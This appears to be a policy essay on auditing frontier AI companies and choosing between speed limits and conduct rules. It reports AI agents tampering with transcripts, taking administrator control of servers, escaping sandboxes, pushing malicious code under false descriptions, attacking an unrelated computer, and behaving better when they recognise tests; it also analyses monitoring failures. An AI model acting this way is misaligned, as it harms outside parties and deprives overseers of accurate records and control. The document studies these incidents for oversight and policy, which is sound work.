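The agents had also tampered with the evidence. They had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran, and METR found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments. However, by July 19 agents had gained administrator control over the computers that stored the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the next day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but can't rule it out. Like a financial auditor, an AI auditor has to worry that a company may falsify its records, but also that the model may do so without the company knowing.

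The investigators also had to rely on an AI model to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (fragments of text). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

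Despite these problems, the inquiry established a lot about what the agents did and why, but much less about whether OpenAI followed its own procedures. OpenAI chose the dates to examine, and the inquiry didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation or its planned fixes. A law on safety plans would need an auditor who could look into all of these. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

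Companies also have trouble finding out what their own models have done, and preparing for an outside inspection can help. Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for break-ins during its cyber tests, and it disclosed three in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the outside inspector, it noticed a group that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

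Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. Six people each reading one flagged transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need almost 13 years of working days to finish. Auditors will therefore have to use AI for most of this reading, so the effectiveness of a law that relies on audits will depend partly on how well AI can review transcripts.

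### How likely a catastrophe is

Even an auditor with full access to an AI company couldn't look up the chance of a catastrophe. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic tries to show that the risk from misaligned models is low by defending a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects everything they do.

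Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

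This is a much weaker reassurance than the headline conclusion suggests, since models that are safe mainly because they lack ability may stop being safe as they improve. The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider could have reached the same overall conclusion from the public report but would have trusted the monitoring too much. The review was also fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and the reviewers didn't have access like an employee's.

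Access to private documents also mattered when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report said that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version. There, the central estimate was just under two, but Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was.

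METR put much more work into its own estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of a standard capability index, recent growth was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

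Even with unusually good access, the range of plausible answers about the speed of past progress remained wide, and that speed is far easier to measure than the chance of a future disaster. Assessors applying a cap on monthly risk would have to distinguish a 0.9% chance from a 1.1% chance of something that has never happened, which nobody can do reliably now.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's July inquiry, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague to prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, testing many hypotheses and publishing their evidence, before anyone certifies a company as safe.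 The October review supports this view, because METR was able to identify weak parts of Anthropic's argument, and this was more useful than its verdict that the risk was low.

### Models that recognize tests

One reason for the uncertainty is that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it doesn't recognize as tests, and never in those it does. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests would see about 10 cases of misbehavior if the model recognized none of them, and about 5 if it recognized half. Either result would show a problem. But if the model recognized 99% of the tests, only the other 10 could reveal misbehavior, and the auditor would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

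An auditor who knew how often the model recognizes a test could correct for this, but the model may not reveal that. The most important tests may also be the easiest to recognize, because real work rarely gives a model an obvious chance to seize control of a data center. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its newest flagship model showed more signs of recognizing tests than the previous one, so the problem may be getting worse as models improve.

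The opposite mistake, treating a real situation as a test, can also be dangerous. In the break-in from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a hacking exercise that it had accidentally made impossible. It tried to quit eight times, then found another organization's computer on the internet and attacked it. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the computer might belong to an unrelated third party. Teaching models that strange situations are usually tests could cause more such accidents, which might be prevented by teaching them to treat every situation as real.

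Auditors can reduce their dependence on staged tests by keeping their tests private, examining a model's internal workings for signs that it is holding back, or studying records of its real work. Brundage and colleagues include the search for deliberate underperformance in moderate assurance. Records of real work are probably the most convincing evidence about ordinary misbehavior, such as ignoring instructions. But they can't show what a model would do if it ever had a good opportunity to take control, which matters most for the risk of catastrophe.

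### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. About a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work.

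Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Faculty, Accenture's AI business, but these partnerships are at an early stage and involve more limited access. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

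Anthropic has therefore kept its main promise, though on a small scale. The ban on examining architecture may matter if, for example, a regulator wanted to reward companies for building models whose reasoning people can follow, because an evaluator might then need to know how the model works. It is also too early to judge what the embedded team can achieve. METR's November assessment came from a separate, earlier arrangement, as Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

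Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said that six people can't audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away.

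Gyges is right that the evaluator has no authority over Anthropic, which could end this arrangement whenever it wanted, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But an evaluator without power can still embarrass a company. While Anthropic was preparing for its stock market debut, METR concluded that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors and legislators wouldn't have learned that from Anthropic's own report.

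### Who pays, who appoints and what the public sees

METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses. It does accept free credits for using their models, worth an estimated $400,000 during the July inquiry. This exception is sensible because the credits supported the inquiry, not METR's salaries. But donations may not be enough to pay for permanent teams at every frontier company. If the government collected a fee from developers and passed it on to auditors, auditors would have more money without having to please a particular client.

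Besides money, social ties and concern about future access can threaten an auditor's independence. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions when it wrote up the July inquiry. It stands by its conclusions, but an auditor with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had to worry about future invitations.

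Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that this concerns experts. For high assurance, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also propose standard contracts so that companies can't seek out a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would address the temptation for paid auditors to be lenient, but they would do less about social ties, because many people who know enough to audit a frontier lab have friends at one.

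Publication rights have improved during 2026, at least for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, although it did neither. It can't veto the embedded team's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covered. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as SecureBio, still need permission to publish.

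Redactions can remove much of what makes a review convincing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up too, which would make the risks worse.

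This is a reasonable argument for hiding a method that makes research faster, but a much weaker one for hiding a monitoring system's failures, which competitors could learn from without becoming more dangerous. Cotra argues that published evidence lets companies copy one another's safety methods, lets outside scientists join the discussion, and shows which evaluators are good. A law could partly satisfy both sides by requiring that the full report go to a regulator with its own experts, who could check the auditor's reasoning and reject unnecessary redactions.

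### Results that would justify relying on audits

Whether audits are good enough to support a law is something that governments and companies could test. These results would be persuasive:

- Auditors find violations that someone has planted. A regulator could secretly arrange for a few employees to mislabel some compute or switch off a monitor. If the auditors found 29 out of 29 such violations, the regulator could be about 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of violations of that kind.
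- Two teams that work separately measure how a company used its compute and get nearly the same answer, including on a site where the company has deliberately hidden some chips as part of the test.
- When a serious incident comes to light, the auditors have usually reported it already. Anthropic's January break-in would have failed this test, because nobody noticed it until August.
- The rate at which a model misbehaves in tests is close to the rate in records of its real work.
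- An auditor publishes something that badly damages a company and still has full access the following year.

Audits of compute will probably pass such tests first, followed by audits of whether companies keep to their plans. Legislators could attach large fines to those findings once the evidence is good enough. Passing these tests wouldn't show that an auditor can estimate the chance of an AI takeover. Until someone finds a way to check such estimates, a regulator could use them to decide which companies to inspect more closely, but a law shouldn't make permission to train a model depend on whether the figure is 0.9% or 1.1%.

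## Whether speed or conduct is the source of the danger

An auditor can check whether a company kept to a compute limit or a safety plan, but legislators have to decide which of these to require. Their choice depends on why AI development is dangerous. There are two main explanations, and each leads to testable predictions.

One explanation is that the danger comes from careless conduct, with companies knowing about precautions that would prevent most serious accidents but not always taking them. If so, a company that isolates its tests, monitors its agents and stops after a warning should have far fewer serious incidents, even at full speed, and this should stay true as models improve.

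The other explanation is that nobody yet knows which precautions would work on much more capable models, and finding out takes time. If so, even careful companies will keep having serious incidents, which will get worse as models improve.

Both views could be right about different models. Monitoring might be enough for this year's agents but useless against a model that can fool the monitor. Haste can also cause carelessness, for example when an engineer with a deadline skips a check. In that case, either a speed limit or a strict rule about checks might help.

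### The July incident as a test

The reported failures at OpenAI fit the first explanation better, with one important exception.

| What went wrong | Rule that could have caught it | Evidence of haste |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the test's tasks were impossible. | Check that tasks have solutions before giving them to agents. | Possible, since checking takes staff time |
| Agents that should have been isolated shared a service with exploitable flaws. | Have outsiders attack the sandbox first. | None reported |
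| OpenAI didn't run its monitors on the tests. | Require monitoring whenever agents use tools. | Weak, since OpenAI already had the monitors |
| Staff saw agents breaking rules in May and June, but the work continued. | Stop and investigate after such a warning. | Possible, since stopping would have delayed the tests |
| OpenAI resumed testing three days after finding that agents had taken over a service. | Require a new safety case or approval. | The strongest sign of haste |
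| The model kept looking for forbidden methods when it got stuck. | No known rule reliably prevents this. | Unclear, though researchers may need more time to solve it |

Known precautions would have helped with the first five failures. The last, however, is a tendency that OpenAI can reduce but doesn't know how to remove. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If ChatGPT's public setup had cut that number by the factor of 100 or more that OpenAI later measured, up to about 7 would still have taken part. That may be too few to succeed, but an agent that finds a way out can share it with others.

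There is less evidence about haste. Three days was a short time to repair the service and decide that testing was safe, but a company without competitors might have made the same decision. METR's inquiry didn't cover how OpenAI reached its decision. According to Fist and Khan, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has reported a similar but simpler incident. The institute isn't racing to sell a model, so commercial pressure can't be the only cause of such accidents, although AI companies' release dates might still affect its schedule.

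One incident can't show whether speed or conduct is the source of the danger. OpenAI's agents were easy to notice because they built a message board and knocked a service offline. Precautions that would have stopped them might not stop a more capable model that hides what it is doing. There is also no slow frontier developer to compare with OpenAI, so nobody can tell how often the same tests would go wrong if developers weren't racing.

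### A model of what extra time is worth

Economic models can at least show what each explanation implies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models one company from when AI fully automates software engineering until AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers.

| Variable | Meaning | Value in the main example |
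|---|---|---|
| F | Capability of the company's best model | Rises from 0 to 1 in 18 months at full speed |
| K | Total compute | Doubles every six months |
| x, s, i | Shares of compute for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% |
| S | Accumulated safety knowledge | Starts at 0 |
| a | Productivity of safety research | Unknown to the regulator; 1 is the central value |
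| h | Danger of having a model of a given capability for a month | Rises steeply with capability |
| k | Danger of each step to a more capable model | Rises steeply with capability |

The hazard is the monthly rate at which humans permanently lose control of AI, if they haven't already:

hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Each increase of 0.69 in safety knowledge halves the hazard of every later model. At the central value for research productivity, a month of safety research using the usual 5% of the company's compute reduces that hazard by 8.3%. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns by studying models it already uses. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so devoting all of the company's compute to safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

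Slowing down therefore lets researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but it also means people live with each dangerous model for more months. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

The main numbers come from the example by Lifland and colleagues, which assumes that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The numbers follow from that judgment, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

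### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, which is about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival might otherwise catch up. Gan works out whether it can keep both promises:

1. Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
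2. The company therefore needs ln(57) ≈ 4.05 units of safety knowledge, enough to halve the hazard almost six times.
3. At the central productivity, a company that used all its compute for safety would gain 0.236 units a month. It would need 4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months.
5. If safety research were less than 17.2 / 30 ≈ 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could keep both promises.

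That minimum is optimistic because it leaves no compute for building the models. Gan also describes a plan that leaves some. The company does only safety research for the first year, while its total compute quadruples. It can therefore repeat its original development path afterward with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and the rest continues to go to safety research.

This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the central value. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and at the central value it is 2%. The plan's major drawback is that customers get no service for 30 months. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

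Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the regulator has to make its promises without knowing this. If it promises both a low hazard and a short delay, it may be unable to deliver both.

### Six rules under different assumptions

Gan also compares six rules:

- **Compute floors** reserve minimum shares for customers and safety research.
- **A customer pause** gives all compute to customers for a year.
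- **A safety pause** moves the compute for capability research to safety research for a year.
- **A research lag** makes the company use older models for AI research.
- **A safety floor** moves compute from customers to safety research without slowing capability research.
- **A risk ceiling** limits the hazard. When the company reaches the limit, it slows down and moves the freed compute to safety research.

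Every rule except the safety floor delays some level of capability by up to a year. The table shows by how many percentage points three of the rules reduce the 75% chance of catastrophe. A minus sign means the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

| Assumption | Compute floors | Safety pause | Risk ceiling | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 58.6 | 54.8 | 10.5 | Floors |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 15.3 | 20.8 | −24.5 | Safety pause |
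| Safety research is half as productive | 34.7 | 35.0 | −20.8 | Safety pause |
| Safety research is 1.5 times as productive | 68.1 | 65.5 | 60.1 | Floors |
| Productivity triples as models improve | 63.2 | 55.3 | 65.0 | Ceiling |
| Half of safety knowledge stops applying to stronger models | 47.2 | 41.9 | −1.9 | Floors |
| Safety research benefits from growing compute | 70.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | Ceiling |
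| A fifth of safety compute also advances capability | 58.6 | 48.7 | −23.9 | Floors |
| A quarter of the hazard comes after the final model | 60.3 | 54.3 | 19.8 | Floors |
| The final model's hazard continues afterward | 64.3 | 55.5 | 52.3 | Floors |

In the main example, the safety floor removes 29.1 points, about half as much as the compute floors, and causes no delay. The customer pause removes 12.3 points and the research lag removes 6.8.

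Delay helps little if safety research produces no knowledge. In that case, compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag raises it by 16.8, because people spend longer with dangerous models. An early pause still lowers the chance by almost 5 points, because the company's compute keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If hazard rises more steeply when progress is very fast, the pause could increase the chance of catastrophe.

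The comparison can't show whether careless conduct matters more than missing knowledge, because Gan's company always uses everything it has learned. But the same formula can show how much better conduct might help. Suppose companies started taking precautions they already know about, and this divided the hazard by the same factor at every level of capability.

| Known precautions divide the hazard by | Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Safety research that gives equal protection, at the usual 5% share |
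|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 75% | None |
| 2 | 50% | 8 months |
| 10 | 13% | 27 months |
| 100 | 1.4% | 53 months |

A tenfold reduction in the hazard would do slightly better than the compute floors, which leave a 16% chance of catastrophe, without slowing development. But in Gan's example, three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed company crosses in its last three months. If the precautions cut the hazard tenfold in the first half and then stopped working, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 66%. So even very good results with today's agents wouldn't show that conduct rules are enough for the most dangerous models.

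### Do companies spend too little on safety?

Underspending on safety would also be bad conduct, and it would worsen the shortage of knowledge. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a figure of about 6% for the share of Anthropic's research compute that went to safety work in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. A group of leading AI researchers has called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

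These figures don't show how much would be enough. Gan's paper doesn't test whether companies spend too little on safety either, because the company in it follows a regulator's orders. It does estimate that raising the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 14.8%, with all of the extra compute coming from customers, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending more of it early, so that the knowledge protects more of the later work, would cut the chance to 51%. No model would arrive later, but customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service during the 18-month period.

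Slowing capability research as well improves this result by less than one point, so the first gains in safety require more safety work but hardly any delay. Slowing down matters more once customers have little service left to give up. If the regulator may take six times as much service from customers, the best plan without slowing leaves a 30% chance of catastrophe. Slowing capability research cuts this to between 14% and 21%, depending on how much of the company's compute customers can eventually use.

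*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an economic explanation for why companies wouldn't spend the extra money voluntarily, even if it does this much good. A company that moves faster gets a better chance of leading the market, while everyone shares the added risk. With three companies racing, each accepts another month of delay only if it lowers total hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule for all three, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the gap comes from competition to lead the market. But Gan set the strength of that competition to match an assumed speed, so the size of the gap isn't evidence about real companies.

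The same model suggests that a conduct rule can make companies go faster. When companies must use 25% of their compute for safety, they raise capability research from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to 54%. The model probably exaggerates the problem, because its companies earn nothing from serving customers along the way. But it suggests that a minimum for safety research works better when combined with a limit on capability research.

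### Slowing down early or late

Lifland and colleagues favor pacing but don't think a constant limit on compute is the best way to do it. They argue that a well-run risk cap would be better because it would slow companies most near the end, when the danger is greatest and time is most valuable, and would reward safer methods, such as withdrawing a misbehaving model until the company has good safeguards for it. A company with strong evidence of safety could go faster and would then have more time to use capable models for safety work.

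In Gan's main example, compute floors lower the chance of catastrophe by 58.6 percentage points and the ceiling lowers it by only 10.5. This seems to contradict the first reason, but the difference comes from when the company prepares. Under the ceiling, it works at full speed for about a year, reaches the limit with little safety knowledge, and then spends many extra months with a model that is already dangerous, which leaves a 64.5% chance of catastrophe. A company that spent the first year on safety research could obey the same ceiling and deadline with only a 2% chance of catastrophe.

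A risk cap is therefore much more useful if companies prepare for it early, and a monthly limit gives them little reason to. Lifland and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their proposal, since a company could keep next month's risk low while neglecting research that takes years. They describe several other ways it could fail:

- The assessors may be wrong, or the government may ignore them.
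- Companies will press assessors to call their models safe, and a weak system could crowd out rules that are harder to game.
- If security is poor, it may be better to slow down while models are weaker, because rivals would have less to steal.

They also worry that a government could misuse the assessments.

In Gan's comparison, the ceiling does best when productivity triples as models improve or when safety research benefits from growing compute. Lifland and colleagues expect similar conditions, because they think capable models will make time more valuable. Even in Gan's best cases, the ceiling beats the compute floors by less than 3 points, while in other cases it can lose by more than 80. This favors compute floors while nobody knows how productive safety research is. But Gan's model leaves out the second advantage of a risk cap, because the company in the model can't choose a safer design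 or withdraw a bad model.

When a pause starts may matter less than how well it is used. Gan tests a 12-month safety pause, assuming that productivity triples and half of early knowledge stops applying to stronger models. Under those assumptions, the best time to start is just after month 9, but starting then rather than at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 3 more percentage points.

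A speed limit could also change as evidence arrives. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Developing it is risky because it may be irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. They find that a limit that adapts to new information protects the public even if the regulator doesn't know how the company learns. In June 2026, a month before the OpenAI incident, they wrote that scaling up AI had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. The incident makes the claim about harm harder to defend, but it supports the claim about learning, since OpenAI learned things from it that a pause in May probably wouldn't have taught it.

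### Restricting only the risky research

The Institute for Progress takes a position between the two sides. Fist and Khan would limit particular uses of AI in AI research instead of slowing everything. The government would first identify which activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A threshold might depend on how fast the work is going or what kind of ability it develops. If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and compute to other work:

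- Companies could build applied tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.
- They could develop better ways to control AI models.
- They could strengthen society's defenses, for example by using AI to fix security flaws in open-source software.

Like the nine-month lag, the proposal could appeal to people with very different forecasts, because it would have little effect unless AI began to improve itself rapidly. Fist and Khan also argue that a government with no plan might respond to a crisis with a much cruder measure, such as a ban on data centers.

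Fist and Khan don't say where to set the thresholds, which is the difficult part. They ask how much time policymakers would have to act if progress were exponential. If it took months of analysis to tell whether a threshold had been crossed, the answer might come too late. One of their seven preparations is to extend the US lead in AI, to allow more time for managing the risks. That is hard to combine with moving resources away from the frontier, unless the lead comes from better security or from slowing rivals.

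It is also unclear how easily companies could use their compute for something else. In a filing quoted in Gan's paper on safety spending, Anthropic told investors that customers have historically wanted more compute than it had, which suggests that customers would use more. But it also warned that some of its infrastructure may not suit its needs if those needs change.

### What triggers a delay

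Strict conduct rules also slow development, as a compulsory version of OpenAI's training pause would. Conduct rules and speed limits often differ mainly in what starts a delay and what ends it.

| Rule | The delay starts when | The delay ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | The law takes effect. | The government changes the law. |
| Waiting period | A new model finishes training. | A fixed number of days has passed. |
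| Stop after an accident | Something goes wrong. | The company explains the cause and fixes it. |
| Risk cap | The estimated risk reaches the limit. | The estimate falls. |
| Safety case | The company wants to take a major step. | Reviewers accept its argument. |

Some of these conduct rules could delay AI longer than an explicit speed limit. In Gan's main example, meeting the risk ceiling takes 12 months of delay. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, it takes 25 months, and if research is a quarter as productive, it takes 52. Compute floors keep the delay at a year in all three cases but leave a higher risk when research is less productive. A safety case could take even longer if Westover is right that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing one for a dangerous model.

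When nobody knows whether a model is safe, a rule that makes a company stop only after an accident lets it continue, while a rule that requires a safety case does not. Supporters of conduct rules who want to avoid long delays therefore have to either let companies take risks that nobody understands or show that safety research will find answers quickly.

### Evidence that could change people's minds

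OpenAI's decision to require monitoring in training and tests is a chance to test the first explanation. If serious escapes become much rarer over several generations of models without a slowdown, the case for conduct rules would look stronger. If agents keep escaping from well-run tests with the monitors on, the case for limiting speed would improve. The raw number of incidents could mislead, because better monitoring also means more are detected, so it would be fairer to count only those that damage outsiders' systems.

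Companies could also measure how much extra time improves safety. A company could take its best safety methods from January and from July, apply each set to copies of the same new model, and compare how often the copies misbehave. At Gan's central value for productivity, six months of safety research at the usual share should cut the hazard by about 40%. At half that productivity, the cut should be 23%. Repeating the test on a much stronger model would show whether the older methods still worked. The test would measure misbehavior, not the risk of losing control of AI, but even a rough measurement would be better than an assumed number.

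Auditors could test whether haste causes carelessness by checking whether staff dismiss more alerts in the weeks before a release. If they do, a waiting period might prevent accidents even if researchers learned nothing new during it. If staff give alerts the same attention all year, better training and a firm rule about when to stop would probably prevent more accidents than a waiting period.

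## Which rules hold up against rivals, capture and government abuse

A rule that targets the right danger can still fail because of competition or politics. A foreign rival may ignore it, or a court may treat the companies that agreed to it as a cartel. The industry may shape it to its own advantage, and officials may use it against a company they dislike.

### China and the American lead

The usual objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. If the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would eventually overtake American ones, and the danger of AI escaping human control would come from Chinese models instead.

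Lifland and colleagues think the United States leads China by about 4 to 8 months in raw capability, which is enough to slow down for a while. Much of China's progress comes from training on the output of American models (distillation) and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so slower American progress would also slow China. They estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely.

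These estimates allow a rough calculation of how much a delay would shorten the American lead. Suppose a 6-month lead that stays constant when both countries work normally. If the United States halted, China would need 12 months to make 6 months' worth of progress, so it would move at half its usual speed. If China slows in proportion to any smaller American slowdown, each month of American delay shortens the lead by about half a month. The loss is a third of a month with a 4-month lead and two thirds with an 8-month lead. The lead always runs out after 12 months of delay, which fits the view of Lifland and colleagues that a domestic slowdown can gain at most a year or so.

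The table applies this to delays estimated for several rules.

| Rule | Delay to American AI | Cost, out of a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors, in Gan's model | 12 months | The whole lead |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | About 1 month |
| A pause after an accident, like OpenAI's | A little over 2 weeks | About a week at most |
| Risk ceiling, if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes | 25 months | The whole lead, with 13 months still to go |
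| Monitoring, safety plans or liability, while they don't stop any work | Little or none | Little or none |

Conduct rules usually give up less of the lead over rivals than limits on speed do, but only because they seldom stop a company for long. A regulator that demanded a safety case nobody could make would give up the lead as surely as a pause would.

Some conduct rules could protect the United States' lead. Lifland and colleagues warn that American companies are far from able to keep a determined government out of their systems, so China might get a powerful model right after an American company builds it. A six-month lead would help little if a rival could copy the model in a week. A slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security could leave the United States further ahead when the most capable models arrive.

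Critics reply that China would catch up while the United States slowed down. Lifland and colleagues answer that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This is the weakest part of their case, because the government would have to notice in time, and companies would then be rushing just as their models became most dangerous. The American lead may also be near the bottom of their range. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Many of the open-weight models are Chinese.

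Approval rules and private standards have one advantage over limits on speed in dealing with foreign rivals. A law can make any model sold in the United States pass a test, whoever built it, while a cap on American data centers has no effect on Chinese ones. But customers can avoid the test by running an open-weight model on their own computers, and the test doesn't affect experiments inside a Chinese lab. American liability law has a similar gap, since a victim who won a case against a Chinese developer might never collect damages.

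### Trading chips for a slowdown

An agreement with China could gain much more time than a domestic rule could. Amodei wants to seek one while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published shortly after his September essay, argues that the two aims conflict.

If the United States and China agreed not to use AI to improve AI algorithms, but the United States kept its chip restrictions, China would do better to refuse. It has fewer chips, so better algorithms are its best chance of catching up, and the agreement would preserve the American advantage. The article therefore proposes a trade in which China accepts limits on recursive self-improvement and the United States lets it buy chips on equal terms. Nuclear arms control is the precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal arsenals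 because neither would agree to permanent inferiority. The United States would keep the restrictions as leverage until there is a deal.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is more pessimistic, and judges that China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. Chinese state media have also been hostile to Amodei's plan. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. But China Daily is objecting to exclusion, which the trade is meant to address.

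The trade does explain why China might sign. Its main risk is that the United States can't take the chips back, so if China broke the agreement, it would be a much stronger competitor than it is now. Selling the chips in stages, as inspectors confirm that China is complying, would reduce this risk. Inspectors would also have to be able to check the limits, which favors caps on compute over judgments about whether a lab is careful enough. Liability is no use in these negotiations, because neither government can promise how its courts will decide.

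### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

American companies also face a legal obstacle at home, the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. But they treat some, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", and a company can't defend these by showing that they did some good.

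Holland & Knight warn that a court could classify a pact to slow AI development as a limit on output. A court would probably be more lenient toward companies that paid for safety research together but set their own schedules. A safety motive may not protect a pact. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended their agreement not to compete on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defense.

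| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Tell one another about security flaws and accidents | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Test models or do safety research together | Usually low, if each company still sets its own release dates |
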